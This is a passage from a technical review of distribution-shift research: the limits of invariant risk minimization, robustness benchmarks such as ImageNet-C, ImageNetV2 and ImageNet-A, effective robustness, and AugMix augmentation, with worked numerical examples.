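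| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on gray images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible model that ignores color | 75 | 75 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 |

A simplified version shows why the penalty works here. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) replaced each image with two values, X1 for the digit and X2 for the color. X1, X2 and the label Y are each either +1 or −1. The error is half the squared difference between the prediction and Y.

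The product of color (X2) and label averages 0.8 in the environment where they agree 90% of the time and 0.6 in the other, so the best weight for color in the pooled data is 0.7. A model that predicts 0.7 · X2 has a gradient of 0.7² − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.07 in the first environment and 0.7² − 0.7 × 0.6 = +0.07 in the second. A model that predicts 0.5 · X1 has a gradient of 0.5² − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0 in both.

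Summed over the two training environments, the color model has an error of 0.51 and the digit model 0.75, so ordinary training selects the color model. The penalty adds 0.0098λ to the color model's total and nothing to the digit model's, so the digit model has the lower total once λ exceeds about 24. In the test environment, the color model's error is 1.305, compared with 0.375 for the digit model and 0.5 for a model that always predicts zero.

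Kamath and colleagues noted that Arjovsky's team had chosen the settings for IRMv1's published result, including λ, partly by accuracy in the test environment, which a real user would not know. This is called oracle model selection. When Kamath's team reran the task with random settings, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test error than ordinary training overall. But when they picked the settings that best met IRMv1's objective on the training environments, the model did worse than always predicting zero. They knew of no principled way to choose λ, a problem that the DomainBed comparison of 2020 had also raised.

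### How many environments the method needs

Colored MNIST has one misleading feature and two training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a more general result for linear models. If the input has d dimensions and the representation keeps r of them, about d − r + d/r sufficiently different training environments ensure that any relation stable across them is stable in every environment. With d = 100 and r = 10, that is 100 environments. They called the theorem pessimistic because two environments had often been enough in their experiments. They could not prove a counterpart for nonlinear models.

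*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that IRM can fail when there are too few training environments. In the paper's model, each input mixes invariant features, whose relation to the label is fixed, with dₑ environmental features, whose relation to the label varies between environments. The analysis assumes unlimited data from each of E environments, so any failure is due to the objective and not to a small sample. In the linear case, the best solution to the IRM objective uses only invariant features if E is greater than dₑ. Otherwise, it also uses environmental features.

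The IRM objective can fail by favoring a classifier that relies on the background of an image. Suppose photographs of cows and camels vary in the greenness and brightness of the background. In country A, cows average +2 on greenness and +1 on brightness, and camels average −2 and −1. In country B, cows average +1 and +2, and camels −1 and −2. Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, but their sum does, because it averages +3 for cows and −3 for camels in both countries. If the random variation around these averages is also the same, the same classifier on the sum is optimal in both countries, so the sum satisfies the IRM condition. Using the sum along with the animal's shape also reduces the training error, so a classifier that uses both scores better on the IRM objective than one that uses shape alone.

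In a country C where cows average −1 on both features, the sum points to the wrong label. Data from C would have exposed the problem, because no weighted combination of the two features has the same useful relation to the label in all three countries. In general, each environment adds one equation that the weights must satisfy, and each environmental feature adds one unknown. A misleading combination exists whenever there are at least as many unknowns as equations. Rosenfeld and colleagues also proved that a model using only environmental features can meet the condition and, if those features are informative enough, outperform the best invariant model in training.

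By this count, the three hospital systems in the pneumonia study by Zech and others could rule out at most two shifting features. Chest X-rays from different hospitals differ in far more than two ways. Adding hospitals would help, but dozens of hospitals would also give ordinary training much more varied data.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that looks invariant but is not. It uses only the invariant features on inputs close to those of the training environments, and the same features as ordinary training on all other inputs. It differs from the truly invariant predictor on a tiny share of the training data, at most about 3 examples in 100 trillion for one version with 1,000 environmental features. Its penalty is close to zero, so IRMv1 does little to rule it out. In an environment far from the training ones, however, it matches an ordinarily trained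 predictor on nearly every input. If the relation between the environmental features and the label reverses strongly enough there, it is wrong on at least about 97% of examples.

They concluded that IRM brings no real improvement over ordinary training in this setting. Ordinary training already does well when the new environment resembles the old ones, and IRM may fail in the same way as ordinary training when the new environment differs. They extended the proof to similar methods, including risk extrapolation (REx), which penalizes differences in risk between environments. But the theorem proves only that the bad predictor exists and scores well on the objective, not that training a neural network would produce it. Kamath and colleagues added that the construction relies on training environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize them.

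### What the IRMv1 penalty misses

Kamath and colleagues found a failure unrelated to the number of environments. They used the two-value version of Colored MNIST but made the digit the better clue. The digit agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment, while the color agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% in the test environment. They calculated the exact solution for each method, assuming unlimited data.

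| Method | Error, color 80% reliable | Error, color 75% reliable | Error, test (color 10% reliable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM objective | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The full IRM objective gives the ideal result of equal error in every environment. IRMv1 does worse than ordinary training at test time and relies more on color as λ grows.

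The reason is that IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling all the predictions at once would help. When digit and color agree, the IRMv1 solution predicts the label they indicate with a strength of 0.96, although the best values would be 0.95 in one training environment and 0.93 in the other. When they disagree, it follows the digit with a strength of 0.29, although the best values would be 0.38 and 0.50. Its predictions are therefore too strong when digit and color agree and too weak when they disagree. These errors cancel exactly in the gradient, so the penalty is zero. In the test environment, agreement between digit and color carries no information about the label, but the solution still predicts with a strength of 0.96.

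The solution stays the same however many training environments we add, as long as the color is wrong less than 28% of the time in each. All three trained models in the table base their predictions on the digit, so they all have a test accuracy of 90%. The harm is entirely in their confidence, the problem that most concerned Amodei and others in 2016.

When Kamath's team trained neural networks on this task, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training, although the theory predicted it would do worse. Its failure was clearer in a network that processed shape and color separately. In practice, training may not reach the exact solution the theory describes, and the result may be better or worse than that solution.

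Limited data cause another difficulty because even a truly stable relation varies slightly between environments in a finite sample. Kamath and colleagues took three environments from which IRMv1 with very large λ can learn the right answer and changed the probabilities by at most half a percentage point, about as much as random sampling might change them. After that, the only solution left was to predict zero for everything. A user therefore has to choose a λ large enough to discourage spurious features but small enough to tolerate noise.

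These failures come from the penalty. For the full IRM objective, Kamath and colleagues proved that if the inputs take finitely many values and the environments vary smoothly enough in a technical sense, almost any two environments are enough to identify every invariant predictor. But IRMv1 exists because the full objective is hard to optimize.

### The kinds of shift that favor invariance

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* that whether IRM should beat ordinary training depends on the type of distribution shift. Under covariate shift, p(y|x) is the same in every environment, so all the features together have a stable relation to the label. If the training environments also cover the full range of inputs, both methods approach the same ideal predictor as the data grow.

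IRM and ordinary training also need about the same amount of data. Suppose a researcher chooses among |H| candidate models and wants one whose error is within ν of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. For ordinary training, (8L²/ν²) · log(2|H|/δ) examples are enough, where L is the largest possible error on one example. For IRM, (8L²/ν²) · log(4|H|/δ) examples are enough when |H| is large. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, IRM's figure is 4% higher.

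Ordinary training and IRM differ when some features are effects of the label or share a hidden cause with it. Ahuja and colleagues proved that ordinary training then keeps relying on the misleading features even with unlimited data. For linear and polynomial models, IRM comes within about √ε of the ideal predictor with a number of examples proportional to 1/ε². A later version corrected an error in the proof for linear models without changing the main findings. The result also assumes many environments, so it is consistent with the theorem of Rosenfeld and others. For a polynomial of degree p in n variables, the number of environments needed grows as n^p, so a quadratic model with 100 variables needs on the order of 10,000.

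They tested the prediction on four versions of Colored MNIST. In the original, color is an effect of the label. In the second, a hidden factor links color and label, and the third combines both mechanisms. IRM did much better than ordinary training on these three. But on the second version, its error rate was still 45%, compared with 70% for ordinary training and 50% for guessing.

In the fourth version, the digit determines the label, and the color matches the label only because the experimenters selected more of the matching pairs. The color is as misleading as in the original, agreeing with the label 90% and 80% of the time in training and 10% in the test. But this is covariate shift, because the color gives no further information about the label once the digit is known. IRM and ordinary training performed about equally.

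This matters for photographs, where the label usually comes from a person who looks at the image. If annotators follow the same rule everywhere, p(y|x) stays the same, and the theory predicts little gain from IRM. Ahuja and colleagues noted that this may be true of many standard datasets. Arjovsky and colleagues had made the same point in the paper that introduced IRM, which ends with a dialogue between two fictional students. One student concludes that this is why ordinary training is so good at supervised learning. The other adds that when a perfect predictor exists, ordinary training on data from many environments can also achieve invariance, which is an argument for collecting more varied data instead of using IRM.

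The argument has limits. Nagarajan and others found that models trained in the ordinary way can rely on a misleading background even when the digit determines the class. Also, some labels do not come from the image. Arjovsky's students mention an X-ray labeled with a biopsy result. In such cases p(y|x) may change between hospitals, and a search for invariance may help. Medical researchers therefore had a better theoretical reason to pursue causal invariance than those working with labeled photographs.

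Readers of these papers in 2020 and early 2021 had good reason to doubt that IRM would work with a handful of environments, but less reason to give up on invariance in general. Rosenfeld and colleagues still called invariant causal prediction a promising approach and asked what the right formulation would be for complex data. There is no sign that the theorems influenced the safety agenda of 2021.

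### Limits that apply to any invariance method

Even a perfect algorithm could not establish from the training environments alone that a relation will hold in a new one. In the skin cancer example, the two groups of patients differed only in X1, so the set of all four variables passed the invariance test. Kostin and colleagues noted that IRM would therefore give the same predictor as ordinary training.

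Now suppose that in a new population both causes are higher by t, and the symptom X3 is higher by t at any given level of Y. The symptom X4 keeps its old relation to Y. If each cause and each noise term has a variance of 1, four linear predictors trained on the original groups have the following mean squared errors.

| Variables used | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 (the one cause the method reported) | 2.00 | 3.00 | 11.00 | 102.00 |
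| X1 and X2 (both causes) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X1, X2 and X4 (causes and the stable symptom) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 | 11.44 |

The predictor that uses only X1 does worst at every size of shift, even though invariant causal prediction correctly identified X1 as a cause. The method's guarantee against naming false causes doesn't ensure good predictions. Using both causes is safe, but adding the stable symptom halves the error. The predictor that uses everything is the best of the four until t reaches about 1.22, so ignoring unstable features helps only if the shift is large enough.

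Invariance can also leave more than one predictor to choose from. Kamath and colleagues described a case with two truly invariant predictors. One has an error of 0.47 everywhere. The other has an error of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between environments from about −0.17 to 0.33. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM picks the second predictor, whose error can approach 0.50 elsewhere. The difference is small here, but it comes from the full IRM objective rather than the practical penalty.

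### Choosing among candidates with a few new labels

In a June 2026 paper, Kostin and colleagues studied how much causal knowledge helps when a researcher also has a few labeled examples from the new environment. They consider linear regression. The researcher starts with a collection I of feature subsets that might be invariant, perhaps based on partial causal knowledge, and trains one candidate predictor on each subset with plentiful data from the old environment. The researcher then uses the n_Q new labels to help choose among the candidates.

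A candidate's risk margin is how much its error in the new environment exceeds that of the best candidate. If the best candidate is good enough and the margins exceed roughly log|I|/n_Q, where |I| is the number of candidates and n_Q is the number of labeled examples from the new environment, a suitable procedure can match the best candidate. With eight candidates and 100 labels, this threshold is about 0.02, ignoring constants. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new examples may require margins of about √(log|I|/n_Q), or 0.14. The result also assumes that the inputs in the new environment are not too different from those in the old one.

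The procedure splits the new examples in half. It trains a fresh model on one half and discards every candidate whose predictions are too far from that model's. It then uses the other half to combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average, discards those far from the average, and repeats until nothing changes. If no candidate survives the first comparison, it returns the fresh model. This keeps the result from being much worse than training on the new data alone.

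A good invariant candidate with clear margins can greatly reduce the number of labels needed from a new environment. A regression with 50 variables, trained only on the new environment, needs on the order of 50/0.01 = 5,000 labels to come within 0.01 of the lowest possible error. With the invariant candidate, the number of labels still depends on the number of variables, but not on how close to the lowest possible error the researcher wants to get.

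Kostin and colleagues also proved a lower bound for two candidates. If n_Q is below a constant divided by the margin, no algorithm can reliably avoid an extra error about the size of the margin, even with unlimited data from the old environment. The upper and lower bounds for two candidates therefore match up to constants. It is an open question whether larger collections need the log|I| factor.

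Large shifts tend to produce large margins. In linear models where the new environment adds a shift of size t to some variables, the error of almost any unstable candidate grows in proportion to t², while the error of an invariant candidate stays constant. As t grows, the method therefore needs fewer labels to tell them apart, down to a fixed minimum. In simulations of the skin cancer example, the procedure found the full predictor when shifts were small and the invariant one when they were large. Medium shifts were the hardest. With four labeled examples, the procedure often kept unstable candidates and did worse than the invariant predictor, but with eight it came much closer.

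The candidates still have to be chosen, however. When Kostin and colleagues applied invariant causal prediction to real data on the activity of ten genes, it accepted no subset at all, which they attributed to many unobserved influences on the genes. They then used all 512 subsets of the nine predictor genes as candidates, without relying on causal knowledge.

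## Measurement: test sets of corrupted and naturally shifted images

While theorists studied when invariance methods would succeed, other researchers measured how much accuracy image classifiers lose on unfamiliar pictures. Most started from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, such as dog breeds, tools and vehicles. Some altered ImageNet's test photographs, some collected new ones by the same procedure, and some looked for photographs that existing models misclassified.

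### ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applied 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, which models do not see in training. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather such as snow and fog, and digital effects such as pixelation. Each has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 altered versions. These versions keep the original label because the corruptions do not change which object the photograph shows.

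Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich wrote "Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" (2019) to show which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications. Earlier studies had each chosen their own distortions, and they wanted to prevent "moving goal posts" and selective reporting. They also hoped for future networks that "do not rely on spurious correlations or cues inessential to the object's class", which is also the goal of causal invariance. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, supported the work with a grant.

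The test was meant to measure how models cope with corruptions they have never seen. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), the first version of the paper, therefore banned training on the 75 test corruptions. The 2019 version discouraged the practice and asked researchers to disclose it. Both versions supplied four extra corruptions, such as spatter on the lens, so developers could choose their settings without looking at the test.

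Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each model with AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. If E(s, c) is a model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is:

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] for the model / [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] for AlexNet.

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, and lower is better. For example, AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of images with Gaussian noise, averaged over the five severities. ResNet-50, a network design from 2015, misclassifies about 70.9%, so its corruption error for this noise is 70.9/88.6, or 80%. Its mCE is 76.7%.

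A model can get a good mCE by being more accurate on all images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version, which first subtracts each model's error on clean images. That error is 23.9% for ResNet-50 and 43.5% for AlexNet. For Gaussian noise, the relative corruption error is (70.9 − 23.9)/(88.6 − 43.5) = 47.0/45.1, or 104%, so the noise raises ResNet-50's error slightly more than AlexNet's.

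| Network | Error on clean images (%) | mCE (%) | Relative mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, even though clean error had nearly halved. The results in the last three rows are more encouraging. These networks combine features from many layers or branches, and the largest did best. Removing noise from the images before classifying them raised ResNet-50's mCE to 82.1%, apparently because this also blurred details in images that had no noise.

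The conclusion about AlexNet and ResNet depends on counting lost accuracy in percentage points. AlexNet classifies 56.5% of clean images correctly and loses 45.1 points to noise, or 80% of its clean accuracy. ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% correctly and loses 47.0 points, or 62%. ResNet-50 is clearly more robust when the loss is measured as a share of clean accuracy. To compare models fairly, one needs to know how much accuracy a model with a given clean accuracy would normally lose.

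### ImageNetV2

A programmer can specify blur or fog, but many real differences between sets of photographs are harder to describe. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the ImageNet test set as faithfully as they could. Researchers had tuned models on the same test images for almost a decade, and the team wanted to check whether the reported progress was real.

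The team collected photographs that users had uploaded to Flickr, the source of the original images, during a similar period. Crowd workers then picked out the photographs that showed a given class. The share of workers who pick a photograph is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how easy it is to recognize. For each class, the team chose ten new photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the original images.

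Accuracy on the new set, ImageNetV2, was 11 to 14 points lower for most models. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line fitted the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

A model with 70% accuracy on the original test set gets about 57.5% on the new one, and a model with 80% gets about 68.6%. The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones. They should have lost the most if years of tuning had produced models that fit only the old test images, so Recht and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to a distribution shift toward harder images.

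The size of the drop depended heavily on how they chose the photographs. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test when they took only the ten most frequently selected photographs per class, and 11.8 points lower when they matched selection frequencies. They could not say what made the harder photographs hard, but suggested object size, photographic filters or unusual poses. They wrote that augmentation or robust optimization might close part of the gap if someone could characterize the difference. Otherwise, researchers could collect hard examples and train on them, though entirely new approaches might also be necessary.

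A year later, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that much of the drop came from the matching. Only about ten workers had rated each photograph, so the selection frequencies were noisy. They compared the problem to matching a pile of trick coins, which always land heads, with a pile of fair ones. After ten flips of each coin, a few fair coins will have landed heads every time, so they will match the trick coins on the record even though they are fair.

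Most of the unscreened Flickr photographs were harder to recognize than ImageNet's, so a Flickr photograph's high score was more likely to be due to chance. In a simple model of the process, a share n/(n + α + β) of the matched set has the intended selection frequencies, where n is the number of workers per photograph and α and β describe the spread of frequencies in the Flickr pool. The rest, which is 29% of the set when n = 10 and α = β = 2, resembles the unscreened pool.

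Engstrom and colleagues collected new ratings from 40 workers per photograph. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. After they corrected for the bias, about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. Most of the apparent failure to generalize was therefore due to photographs that people also found harder to label. The correction changes how the drop should be interpreted, but not the models' scores on ImageNetV2 or the line fitted to them.

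### ImageNet-A

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected ordinary photographs that models misclassify. They downloaded images for 200 ImageNet classes from Flickr, the nature site iNaturalist and other sources, deleted every image that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, and picked clear, valid examples by hand from the rest. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 images. The filter left 8,925, a step to diversify the errors left 1,452, and they chose 80 of those. The finished set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs.

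DenseNet-121, which was not used to filter the images, classified about 2% of ImageNet-A correctly. Ordinary classifiers score at least 90% on normal ImageNet images of the same classes, and graduate students scored about 90% on ImageNet-A. Existing augmentation techniques hardly helped, and ten times as much labeled training data raised accuracy by less than 10%. Better network architectures helped more.

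Hendrycks and colleagues said that the filter produced a dataset with "limited spurious cues", because it removed pictures that a model could classify from a cue such as a green pasture. After viewing tens of thousands of candidates, they described many errors in which models relied on such cues, associating snow with shovels, hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. But the filter removed every image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, even when it did so for good reasons. Models also make other kinds of errors on the remaining photographs, such as mistaking a swimming alligator for a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel. A low score on ImageNet-A therefore doesn't measure how much a model relies on background.

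### Effective robustness

By 2020, researchers had proposed many ways to make image models robust and tested most of them on artificially altered pictures. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 existing ImageNet models under 213 conditions to see whether the gains in robustness carried over to unaltered photographs. Besides ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, they used video frames and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes.

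They argued that a robustness measure must control for ordinary accuracy. They took 78 standard models, which had no special robustness training and no extra data, and fitted a line that predicts accuracy on the shifted test from accuracy on the standard one. They fitted it on a logit scale, log(a/(1 − a)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. If β(x) is the predicted accuracy under shift for a model with standard accuracy x, then the effective robustness of a model f is:

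ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is accuracy under shift. A model can have high effective robustness and still be worse in practice, if the method that produced it lowered both accuracies. They therefore also defined relative robustness, which compares a modified model f′ with the original f:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

A useful method should make both positive. The models in the following table are invented, and the predictions use Recht and colleagues' linear fit for ImageNetV2.

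| Model | Standard accuracy (%) | Accuracy under shift (%) | Predicted by the line (%) | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76 | 64.2 | 64.2 | 0 | |
| With method A | 74 | 63.0 | 61.9 | +1.1 | −1.2 |
| With method B | 80 | 68.6 | 68.6 | 0 | +4.4 |
| With method C | 78 | 68.0 | 66.4 | +1.6 | +3.8 |

Method A makes a model lose less accuracy on shifted images than its standard test accuracy would predict, but the model is still less accurate on those images than it was without the method. Method B improves accuracy on both standard and shifted images, but the improvement on shifted images is only what the higher standard accuracy would predict. Only method C improves accuracy on shifted images by more than that.

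Few methods made models more accurate on natural photographs than their accuracy on the standard test set predicted. This gain over the predicted accuracy is called effective robustness, and on ImageNetV2 it correlated only weakly with robustness to corruptions (0.24). For example, a ResNet-50 trained with two augmentation methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, averaged 58.3% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 41.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.1 points.

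There were exceptions. Some augmentation methods helped on one of the video tests, and DeepAugment with AugMix helped on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. Adversarial training, which exposes a model to worst-case distortions, gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on the other video test. But like method A, the adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were less accurate there than the original, by an average of 8.5 points.

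Training on larger and more diverse data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, but it did not always work. On ImageNetV2, effective robustness was 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, 1.5 for one trained on a billion Instagram images, and −0.2 for one trained on 300 million images from Google. When Taori and colleagues trained on as little as 1/32 of the standard training set, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change, so the number of images alone doesn't explain the gains.

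They concluded that robustness on real data would probably need "new algorithmic ideas". The broadest measurements available in 2020 therefore gave only modest support to using more data and little to augmentation. A safety researcher could have read these results as a reason to try causal methods, but they included no evidence that such methods would do better.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models to test how widely the straight-line pattern holds. They found that models with equal accuracy in-distribution usually did not differ greatly out-of-distribution. Existing theory allowed large differences because it gave only loose limits, of the form |acc(D) − acc(D′)| ≤ d(D, D′), where d measures how far apart the two distributions are.

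| Training distribution | Shifted test | Models | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, no pretraining | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

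R² is the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for. Even old methods such as nearest neighbors fell on the same line as deep networks when trained on CIFAR-10. Longer training, more data of the same kind or different settings moved a model along the line but not off it. Pretraining on other data sometimes produced a different line, as with the wildlife cameras. Hendrycks and Dietterich had similarly found in 2019 that architectures hardly deviated from a trend line when networks trained on some kinds of bird were tested on whether they would recognize unfamiliar kinds as birds.

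The pattern failed for some corruptions, including Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, and for a set of tissue slides from different hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from a new one. Strong augmentation reduced this variation but did not eliminate it. The exception matters because theory gave the best reason to expect gains from invariance on medical images. Later work found further exceptions, and *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data and irrelevant features can even reverse the correlation.

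In most of these tests, models did better under shift by doing better on the original task, which made a special training method look less necessary. But Miller and colleagues left open whether raising in-distribution accuracy was the only or best way to do better under shift, and whether robustness methods could improve on ordinary training.

### What a drop in accuracy reveals about its cause

Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of how a line could arise. The difficulty of the photographs follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each classifier has a skill s. The classifier's accuracy is then Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Applying the inverse of Φ to the accuracies puts the results on two test sets exactly on a line. Suppose σ = 1 on both sets and the new photographs are harder by half a unit. A classifier with 76% accuracy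 on the old set gets 64% on the new one, and a classifier with 84% gets 74%. These drops are close to the real ones, although the example contains no spurious correlations. Recht and colleagues stressed that the model was an illustration and not the true explanation.

Spurious correlations can produce an equally good line. Suppose every model has learned the same shortcut and misclassifies any photograph with a misleading background. Such photographs make up 2% of the old test and 12% of the new one. A model that gets 80% of the other photographs right scores 78.4% on the old test and 70.4% on the new one. A model that gets 90% of them right scores 88.2% and 79.2%. Every model's new score is 0.88/0.98 of its old one, so all of them fall on the line and have zero effective robustness, even though the shortcut causes the whole drop. Effective robustness compares a model with other models, so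 it cannot reveal a weakness they all share.

ImageNet-C gives better evidence than ImageNetV2 about what causes a model's errors, because each altered photograph is otherwise nearly identical to its original. If a model recognizes the clean photograph but not the foggy one, the fog is responsible. With ImageNetV2, it is unclear how the new photographs differ from the original set. But ImageNet-C doesn't identify which features a model uses. A slightly noisy photograph of a cow in a pasture still shows the pasture, so a model that recognizes cows by the grass may still answer correctly.

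To test whether a model relies on a particular cue, a researcher has to change that cue and keep the rest the same. Zech and others did this for pneumonia by varying how strongly the hospital predicted the disease. ObjectNet partly does this, because its makers controlled the background, rotation and viewpoint of each object, as *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) notes. But a single accuracy figure for the whole set averages over those factors.

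*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem that researchers cannot observe robustness directly, so they measure a proxy, such as accuracy on a dataset, that may not match the goal. Of 74 surveyed papers that measured an extra requirement such as robustness or fairness, 62 also tried to improve the score, but 59 gave no advice on how developers should use it.

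### Which methods could take the tests

A researcher can download these test sets, run any existing ImageNet classifier on them without retraining it, and report one number. This let Taori and colleagues compare 204 models. The format suited augmentation, larger networks and pretraining because each produces a finished classifier that can be scored immediately.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) also produces a finished classifier, but it needs several training environments. ImageNet has one pooled training set, with no labels for the conditions under which each photograph was taken. With a single environment, IRM reduces to ordinary training.

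The study by Taori and colleagues shows the effect. It included 86 models with some robustness method, but none used domain generalization methods, which train on several labeled environments and are tested on a new one. None were trained with distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the worst error over a range of possible distributions or groups. They explained that they knew of no such models already trained on ImageNet and planned to add some when they became available.

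So the format excluded these methods in practice, though no rule did. Researchers using ImageNet-C could train on any additional data, and its first version appeared a year before IRM, so it could not have been designed to exclude IRM. The format also did not exclude every method with a causal motivation. *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (2020) introduced ReLIC, which learned from ImageNet photographs without using their labels and was tested on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. It was more robust than the similar methods in the comparison.

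ReLIC used augmentation instead of environment labels. As *Pushing the limits of self-supervised ResNets* (2022) explains, it makes two altered copies of each photograph and penalizes the network if the copies differ in how similar they are to other photographs. By choosing the alterations, the designer still decides what should not matter, as with other augmentation. Testing whether a method can find unstable features on its own required datasets with environment labels, such as those in the later WILDS collection, which identify the hospital or camera that produced each image.

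## Training experiments: data augmentation and pretraining

Data augmentation and pretraining were the two main ways to improve accuracy on shifted test sets without giving up ordinary training. Dan Hendrycks was first author of four of the main studies and later of the 2021 safety agenda, so the people who wrote that agenda certainly knew the studies' results.

### AugMix

Networks trained on foggy or noisy pictures to prepare them for fog or noise tend to memorize the particular distortion, so a model trained on one kind of blur may still fail on another. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) tried to prevent this by varying the alterations to the training images so much that memorizing any one of them would help little.

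1. Pick one to three simple operations at random, such as rotating the image, shifting it or reducing its number of color levels, and apply them one after another. This is a chain.
2. Build two more chains in the same way, each starting from the original image.
3. Blend the three results pixel by pixel, with random weights that add up to 1.
4. Blend that mixture with the original image, again with a random weight.

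If the three chains get weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the original gets 60% of the final blend, the new image is 60% original, 20% first chain, 12% second and 8% third. A long chain of operations can distort a picture beyond recognition, but blending keeps the object visible.

The procedure runs twice, so the network sees the original and two altered copies. It gives each a probability for every class: p_orig, p₁ and p₂. The training loss is

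ℓ(p_orig, y) + λ · JS(p_orig; p₁; p₂),

where the first term is the ordinary error on the original image and the second penalizes disagreement among the three predictions. If M is the average of the three, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JS = ⅓ [KL(p_orig‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)],

and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. For example, a network might give "bird" a probability of 0.9 on the original and on one copy but 0.6 on the other, with "plane" as the only alternative. M is then 0.8 for "bird", and the penalty is about 0.06. If all three predictions were 0.9, it would be zero.

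The augmentations excluded operations that overlapped with the test corruptions, such as contrast and brightness changes, and included no noise or blur. On a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, average error over four network designs fell from 29.0% to 12.5%. The experiments also measured each part's contribution for one of those designs.

| Training method | Error on corrupted CIFAR-10 (%) |
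|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9 |
| One random chain per image | 17.0 |
| One random chain, with the consistency penalty | 14.7 |
| Blended chains, no penalty | 13.1 |
| Full AugMix | 11.2 |

Most of the gain came from the variety of augmentations alone. On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered the mean corruption error (mCE) of a ResNet-50 from 80.6% to 68.4%, and it slightly improved accuracy on clean images. On corrupted CIFAR-10, it also reduced the typical gap between models' confidence and their accuracy from 23.0% to 8.5%. Amodei and colleagues had asked for this kind of better calibration in 2016, and a developer could get it by adding a short piece of code to an existing training program.

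### DeepAugment

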